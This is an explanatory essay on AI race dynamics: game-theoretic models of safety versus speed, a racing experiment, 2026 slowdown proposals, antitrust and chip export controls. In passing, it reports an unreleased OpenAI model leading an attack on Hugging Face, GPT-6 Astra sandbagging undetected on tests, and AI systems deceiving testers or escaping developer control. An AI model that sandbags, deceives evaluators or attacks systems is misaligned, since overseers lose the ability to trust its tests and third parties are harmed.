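In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. As in the windfall analysis, each team chooses a level of safety, s, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is again the enmity between teams.

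Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008 on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 1 percentage point more likely, so it also loses 0.005 on average. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to cut safety. This remains true until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain equals the loss.

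The probability of disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Neither team is unusually reckless, so the race is a structural cause of the danger.

With n teams, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams' enmity fell to 0.5, both would choose complete safety. If five teams raced with an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster would be 80%. A larger µ also helps, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when differences in capability mostly decide the race. With two teams and µ equal to 2, the risk falls to zero even at full enmity.

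Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims, and encouraging teams to merge so that fewer compete. They think µ depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

### What the teams know about each other

In this model, knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

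| Enmity and µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, as in the windfall example, a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. When a team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A team that knows neither capability doesn't have either of these reasons to cut safety further.

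Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 1 and µ is 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust, and they acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of it. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. If teams could respond, information might help them hold one another to an agreement.

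### Delay, a prize and a shared danger

The 2013 model also leaves out anything people might learn during a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes such learning. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and services for customers.

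In the baseline, racing companies put 50% of their computing power into research on stronger models and 5% into safety. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not estimates of the actual risk.

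Delay gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn makes every later system less dangerous. But it also means living with each dangerous system for longer. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. At the racing speed, a month's delay lowers H by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net fall is 0.083 (the difference is due to rounding), which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would only add danger.

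Companies race despite this benefit because the first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who finish together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish at the same time. If every company finished a month earlier, no company's chance of winning would change.

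The other force is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three have at stake, but a company that speeds up considers only its own expected loss.

Suppose a company could finish a month earlier. Getting its money sooner is worth 0.25% of its stake, and better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%, making 2.75% in total. Because the company is one of three, it adds a third as much hazard as if all three had sped up together. It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month's delay equals 2.75%, which happens when the month is worth 8.25%. In general, racing companies stop speeding up when the value of a month reaches

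N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. The baseline gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

A common rule would set the same level of research for all three companies. One of them would win the prize whatever the level, so as a group they would gain only 0.25% from being paid earlier, and they would take all the added danger into account. They would keep delaying until another month of delay was worth only 0.25%, a thirty-third of the value at which racing companies stop delaying.

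### The remedies in Gan's model

Gan uses the model to compare several ways of reducing the danger.

| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| One company cuts its research to the level of the common rule | 57% |
| Every company puts 25% of its computing power into safety, but they still race | 53.6% |
| A common rule that may delay completion by at most 12 months | 47% |
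| A common rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% |
| A common rule, with 25% for safety at every company | 4.1% |

The higher safety share helps less than it could, because companies respond by raising research on stronger models from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the safety requirement allows. They take the extra computing power from serving customers, whose payments during the takeoff period do not count in the model. A real company would lose revenue by doing this and might not shift as much. The White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, would not slow the race in this model.

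When one company slows alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule and close to the 21 points from raising the safety share at all three companies. But the company that slows would give up much of its chance of winning the prize, so it would have a reason to speed up again.

The common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. It cuts research on stronger models to 0.06% of computing power, which almost halts it at first. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so after 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times as much, and even this share supports a lot of research. But investors might not keep paying for such growth if companies had almost stopped developing stronger models. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the rule reduces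 the risk only to 47%, so most of its benefit depends on waiting for years.

As in the 2013 model, the number of companies affects the risk, which is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. When there are four or five, the companies put all the computing power they don't reserve for safety into research on stronger models.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No company could then get ahead, and research by any company would advance them all, so they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would benefit too. The model also covers only misalignment, so it leaves out the possibility that publishing the findings could increase misuse.

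### How much depends on the inputs

The prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so the importance of each depends on which Gan removes first. If finishing early no longer improved a company's odds of winning the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule would bring. If companies instead first had to count all the harm their own research could do to the three of them, the risk would fall to 33%, and then removing the reward for speed would account for only 39% of the common rule's effect. Averaged over the two orders, removing the reward for speed accounts for 65% of the effect.

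These shares also depend on how likely racing is assumed to cause a catastrophe. If the probability were 25% instead of 75%, removing the reward for speed would account for 69% of the common rule's effect when it came first and 20% when it came second, an average of 44%. The results support measures that make winning less valuable, such as the windfall clause, when the probability is 75%, and measures that make companies count more of the harm, such as liability and insurance, when it is 25%. However, liability and insurance work poorly for harms larger than a company can pay for.

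Gan did not measure how much a head start matters, but instead used a figure of 2.5 for a one-year lead because it makes companies choose the assumed 50% research share. The large role of the prize therefore follows partly from assuming that companies race that fast.

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot produce a race outcome of 50%, whatever the effect of a head start. Companies still race when the period is this short. If it lasts 9 or 12 months and a one-year lead still multiplies the odds by 2.5, they put 95% of their computing power into research on stronger models.

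The fit also fails if the assumed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the hazard externality alone then push research above 50%, so the prize isn't needed to explain the race. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, which is below this limit. But Gan would expect the probability in the model to be higher than in the surveys, because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff.

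The results are also sensitive to how productive safety research is. If it produced a quarter less knowledge than in the baseline, companies would race at the 95% limit and the risk would be 89%. The common rule maximises the value of the companies and does not count the people who would die or lose their livelihoods in a catastrophe, so a rule designed for the public could be stricter. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

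### When companies might stop racing

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up or slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while neither company is ahead of safety. If either moves ahead, a disaster could happen at any moment and end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

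Suppose a company's profit grows at rate a as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate b as its rival's does. Let h be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the changing rate in the model. There are three possibilities:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (a − b), the companies race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g) × a, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
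- If h is above (1 − g) × a, pacing can last, but a race in which both always go at top speed cannot.

When a is 2, b is 1 and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of top speed, the thresholds would be 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies could have reason to slow down at a much lower level of danger. Faster safety research can reduce the pressure to race as well as make systems safer.

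In the middle range, both companies would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing if each keeps to the safe speed and threatens to race from then on if the other breaks away. Above the upper threshold, a company that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slowed.

The lower range is the most worrying, because "low" describes the danger to the companies, which lose only their future profits in a disaster. A risk that is terrible for the public may still be too small, compared with those profits, to stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also took account of the harm to society. In the lower range, the companies would slow down only if something outside the race changed.

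Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range of h, pacing breaks down once the delay is long enough. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay. As a simplification, the danger also begins only at release, but OpenAI never intended to release the AI model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

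Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of information because they modelled a race with a single round, in which knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut its precautions. When companies compete for years, seeing a rival's progress also lets them respond if it breaks an informal agreement. AI companies update their models repeatedly, so the longer race seems the better description, unless one company expects its next system to put it permanently ahead. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

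### An experiment on falling behind

The threat that sustains pacing works only if companies watch their rivals and respond. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied whether people do this. They ran the experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

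Each player played a technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in each round, whatever the rival chose.

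Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
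|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference. The standardised effect, which divides the difference by the spread between individuals, was 0.03. Their other main prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, also failed.

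The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, with standardised effects of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group. These differences only just reached statistical significance. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. Also, 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

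The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that after a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This may be partly because some pairs played more aggressively throughout. For players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the main analysis, but by 1.3 in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs. The latter result just missed statistical significance.

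The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates instead link being ahead to more risk-taking. If the rival had chosen Safe, each step ahead multiplied the odds of another Unsafe move by about 1.2. Players who were already taking risks may therefore have continued while they were ahead.

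The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. Players might have chosen Unsafe often just because it paid more each round. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality. Players stood to gain or lose only a few pounds and did not answer to a board, regulators or colleagues. The most useful finding is that people may match a rival's risky move. If managers do the same, one company's decision to cut its testing could lead others to cut theirs, and stopping the first cut early could reduce the danger from those companies too.

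### Cheaper computing power

Competition also affects how companies respond to cheaper computing power, which lets them buy more safety research but also lets them and their rivals build stronger systems. Jensen and colleagues study which effect is larger. In their model, companies divide computing power between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster.

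The result depends on three numbers. α and β measure how fast safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power spent on them, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. For identical companies, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times as much computing power doubles performance. If θ is 2, a company that quadruples the computing power it uses for both performance and safety halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. To stay as safe as before, it would have to increase safety research faster than performance, which would make it less competitive. If θ is 0.5, the same fourfold increase improves the odds by about 41%.

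Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Systems that can deceive their testers would be harder to make safe as they became more capable, which suggests a high value. Automated alignment research could lower it, because more capable systems would be more useful for safety work. If θ is high, a policy that makes computing power cheaper for every company would increase the danger even if no company became less concerned about safety.

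Giving only one company a large enough subsidy for computing power would put it so far ahead that it could stop worrying about its rivals and spend heavily on safety. In the model, this can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by making the race closer or by pushing rivals to skimp on safety. Helping the company that takes safety more seriously can also increase the danger unless it is much more cautious than its rivals.

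The large subsidy works only because the prize in the model stays the same however capable the winner's system is. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that if companies value stronger AI for its own sake, the leader may keep increasing performance after its rivals have dropped out. They tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of inputs, but did not give a general mathematical proof.

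### When competition rewards safety

Safety can help a company win customers. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are very safe. In such a market, θ may be low or even negative, because making the product better requires making it safer. A business choosing an AI agent might similarly avoid one that deletes files or attacks other companies' systems. Training an agent to stay within its limits, as these customers want, could also make it less likely to escape its developers' control.

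This incentive is strongest for failures that customers can see and that hurt them. Customers will have trouble judging whether one company's model is less likely than another's to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Most victims of a catastrophe might not be customers, and a criminal may prefer the company with the weakest safeguards. Customers also have no say over a model that a company uses only internally. Some may unintentionally reward dangerous behaviour by preferring an agent that pushes through every obstacle to one that stops to ask for permission.

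Still, competition lets customers punish a careless company by switching to a safer one. If mergers or a large subsidy left a single supplier, the pressure to race would fall, but customers would have nowhere else to go. Neither the 2013 model nor Gan's includes this effect, so both may overstate the benefit of having fewer companies.

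## Limiting competition: shared rules, agreements and control of computing power

A government can weaken the pressure to race without reducing the number of companies. If the same rule binds all competing developers, customers can still choose between suppliers, but a company can no longer get ahead by rushing. Companies could also agree among themselves on a limit, or governments could slow them by controlling the chips they need.

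### What a common rule needs

A shared rule needs a measurable limit, a way to check that companies obey it, and a penalty for those that don't. It must also cover enough rivals.

An inspector can check whether a company waited 60 days before putting a new model to work, but has nothing to measure under a rule to "develop AI responsibly". The rule in Gan's model limits the share of computing power that companies use for research into stronger AI models. That share would be hard to measure, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and do research in the afternoon. An official who counted a company's chips would still need its internal records to know how it was using them. Halving the share from 50% to 25% also delays completion in Gan's model only from 18 months to about 22, partly because the companies' total computing power keeps growing.

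Even if every company is obeying the rule and none is pulling ahead, each still has a reason to cheat, because secretly speeding up would improve its odds of winning. Suppose a secret head start is worth $2 billion to a company and inspectors have a 25% chance of discovering it. The penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors caught 80% of violations, a penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough. Instead of a fine, the penalty can be that the rival resumes racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but this deters cheating only if the rival would find out about it.

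A rule can leave out developers who are far behind, but only while they stay behind. A rule that delayed the leading companies by a year would also have to cover developers who trail them by a few months.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the main attempts to slow the race in 2026 has yet met all four needs.

| Proposal | Limit on speed | Check | Penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None, but it requests tools for setting one | None | None | Nobody |
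| Embedded evaluators, September | None | Outsiders working inside the company | None | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | None | Internal teams and outside auditors | None | Six American companies |
| US–China incident channel, September | None | None | None | Two governments |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | A waiting period and capability thresholds | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block a model | Companies building the most advanced models, if Congress passed it |

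More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down immediately (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a situation in which everyone would do better if all held back, but nobody wants to go first. The letter suggests that rival companies might accept a common rule, although asking for tools requires almost nothing of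 them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He now expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that AI companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. The evaluators would work inside a company with "employee-like access", as some bank supervisors do in banks, and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not given them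 full access of this kind, partly to protect their intellectual property. This could seriously hinder a speed limit, because evaluators might need to see a company's plans for its next model to check whether the company was complying.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not reduce the danger from models that companies use only internally.

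Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor. Gan finds that the accord does not change the incentive to race.

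The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its promises, though the accord still has no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal task force also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four measures into law, which could add a penalty but would still leave companies free to develop as fast as they liked.

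The US–China hotline followed a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American government announced it on 25 September along with a series of talks. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computer systems, for example, officials in Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. The hotline does not limit either country's AI development, but if the two governments use it to exchange accurate reports about small incidents, that experience might make a larger agreement easier to check.

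### Amodei's speed limit

The most complete proposal is in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a law published on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that exceeded certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no values for these thresholds.

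During the waiting period, which would cover the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the period.

How much this would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose that developing the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help, or T days with the new model's help from the start. If the company uses the old model for W days and then switches, it finishes later than it would have without the rule by

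W × (1 − T/180)

| Waiting period | Delay if T is 120 days | Delay if T is 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 5 days | About 13 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 81 days |

With these invented figures, the rule delays a company only slightly when AI gives researchers modest help, but much more when AI does most of the work. Amodei is most worried about the second situation, in which each model could quickly build a better one. The exemption for safety work may be hard to enforce, because research that makes an agent more reliable could also make it more capable, and a company could classify it as safety work. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than an agency that saw only the finished model.

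Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei regards these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not lead to a general slowdown.

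Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a longer delay, especially if customers moved to a rival.

### Agreements between companies

Congress could take years to act, so companies might try to agree on a limit themselves. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes this risky. Amodei describes some of the most useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and thinks they will need government support.

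American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this approach to qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards. Companies would therefore face less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model for hacking ability than by agreeing not to release a new model before June. Gan's model supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but Gan does not claim to have shown that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

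A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public by encouraging poor work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to persuade a court that their case was different. If they failed, private plaintiffs could claim three times their losses.

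In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged companies to coordinate. They called coordinated efforts to slow development "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe. Their support does not protect companies from federal antitrust law. Congress could provide a narrow exemption, or it could limit the pace of development by law. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their rivals, which would also reduce the danger that talks about safety would turn into talks about prices or launch dates.

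A temporary pause linked to a specific danger might be easier to justify than a general slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers would stop together if tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should pause if they found a sufficiently dangerous capability. But the scheme would have to give companies a reason to report such a discovery, because if a company kept quiet, both it and its rivals could continue.

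### Control of computing power

Governments can also slow AI development by restricting the supply of advanced chips. A developer can copy software at almost no cost, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Officials can count the chips, inspect the buildings and stop some sales.

The supply of the most advanced chips is easier to control because only a few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the chips. Together, the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could restrict much of the world's supply, but the restriction would be much weaker if one of them refused to take part.

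Governments could use this control to enforce a common rule, for example by requiring a licence for very large training runs. Export controls have the narrower purpose of slowing developers in one country to extend the lead of those elsewhere. Amodei supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Diario TI reports that Amodei also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres. Without such a limit, a developer who could not buy chips could rent them in another country.

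A larger lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful, but would not make them use it that way. OpenAI could spend the extra time racing Anthropic and Google. Export controls therefore need to be paired with a domestic rule to slow the race as a whole.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that limits on chips are blunt. The limits also become weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁶ computing operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, a company under the cap could train a model that would originally have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations. To keep the rule equally strict, the government would have to halve the cap every year, and the rule would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses.

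Amodei would use capability thresholds instead of caps on computing power to control the pace of development. A capability threshold does not become outdated when training needs less computing power, but officials need reliable tests to tell whether a model has crossed it. Such tests may be hard to design, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when told to do so.

Developers barred from buying the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, smuggle in the restricted chips or train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A ban also gives Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought American products, which could make the controls less effective in the long run.

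The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers have still released models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The controls may have delayed them, but we cannot tell how close to the American leaders they would otherwise be. If they depend heavily on distilling American models, slowing those models would also slow theirs, and the risk of their overtaking would be lower than the present gap suggests.

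### Objections to a shared slowdown

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the first country to build much more powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage, slowing American companies could give that advantage to China. This would be especially dangerous if Chinese developers took fewer precautions.

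The objection is stronger against a long delay than a short one. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most of the benefit of the common rule in Gan's model comes from waiting for years. If American companies waited that long alone, they would lose their lead unless export controls or a slowdown in distillation greatly delayed their Chinese rivals. The largest benefits in the model therefore probably require China's participation.

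A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead much less, but it would do so again with every new model. In the earlier example, with T at 120 days, a 60-day wait delays each model by 20 days, so the lead would shrink by about two months over three successive models. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the United States could manage the risk of a slowdown.

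China may also see a slowdown as an attempt to hold it back. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Proposing cooperation alongside tighter export controls makes that suspicion harder to dispel. But the United States could also use the controls in negotiations, by offering to relax some of them in return for inspections.

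Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Later that month he signed the White House accord and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, stressed the need for public confidence that AI works as intended.

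Individual companies have paused on their own, which supports Zuckerberg's view that managers can act without a shared rule. But these pauses are weak evidence that a company would wait alone for years if safety research needed that long to catch up.

Other critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would end the argument over how long companies should wait, but it would still need a test for which systems are too powerful, and it would need to cover developers in other countries.

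A harder objection concerns the power of whoever enforces the rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to keep officials trustworthy. Le Pogam also fears that large companies, which can afford many lawyers, will write the rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which reduces this danger until one of them grows large enough to compete with the leaders.

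Leaving enforcement to the companies would not solve the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that kept every company in its current position could protect the leader. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough.

The danger from an enforcer depends partly on how much discretion it has. An official who could block any model with an "unacceptable" risk might use that power to punish a company that criticised the government. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for favouritism, but it may be too short for a danger nobody foresaw. Legislators could let an agency extend the period only if it published its reasons and a court could review them. Control of chips could give officials even more power, because whoever allocates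 chips can decide who builds advanced AI.

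## The argument that work on AI systems misses systemic causes

Some researchers argue that alignment training, monitoring and other work on AI systems cannot remove much of the danger, because the danger comes from the conditions in which people build and use those systems. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Conditions around AI systems, such as competition between companies, cause much of the risk of catastrophe.
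2. Work on individual AI systems leaves those conditions as they are.
3. While the conditions remain, blocking one route to catastrophe only leads to another.
4. Therefore, work on individual AI systems cannot prevent much of the risk.

The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Poverty contributes to many deaths from malaria. Mosquito nets do not reduce poverty, but they still save lives, because most of the people they protect do not then die of poverty in some other way. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that work on AI systems achieves little. Work on competition or institutions might achieve even less if those are very hard to change.

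Researchers have defended several versions of the argument, which make different claims and need different evidence.

### Incentives behind accidents and misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, and then recommend measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for attackers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking what set off an avalanche, when it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep. On a steep enough slope, something else would probably have set off the avalanche later.

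Proponents of this argument cite a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

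Better engineering might have prevented this crash, though a better vision system would not have. If the brake had made fewer unnecessary stops, the engineers would have had less reason to switch it off. Technical work can weaken a bad incentive by reducing the drawbacks of the safe option, so the second premise is not always true.

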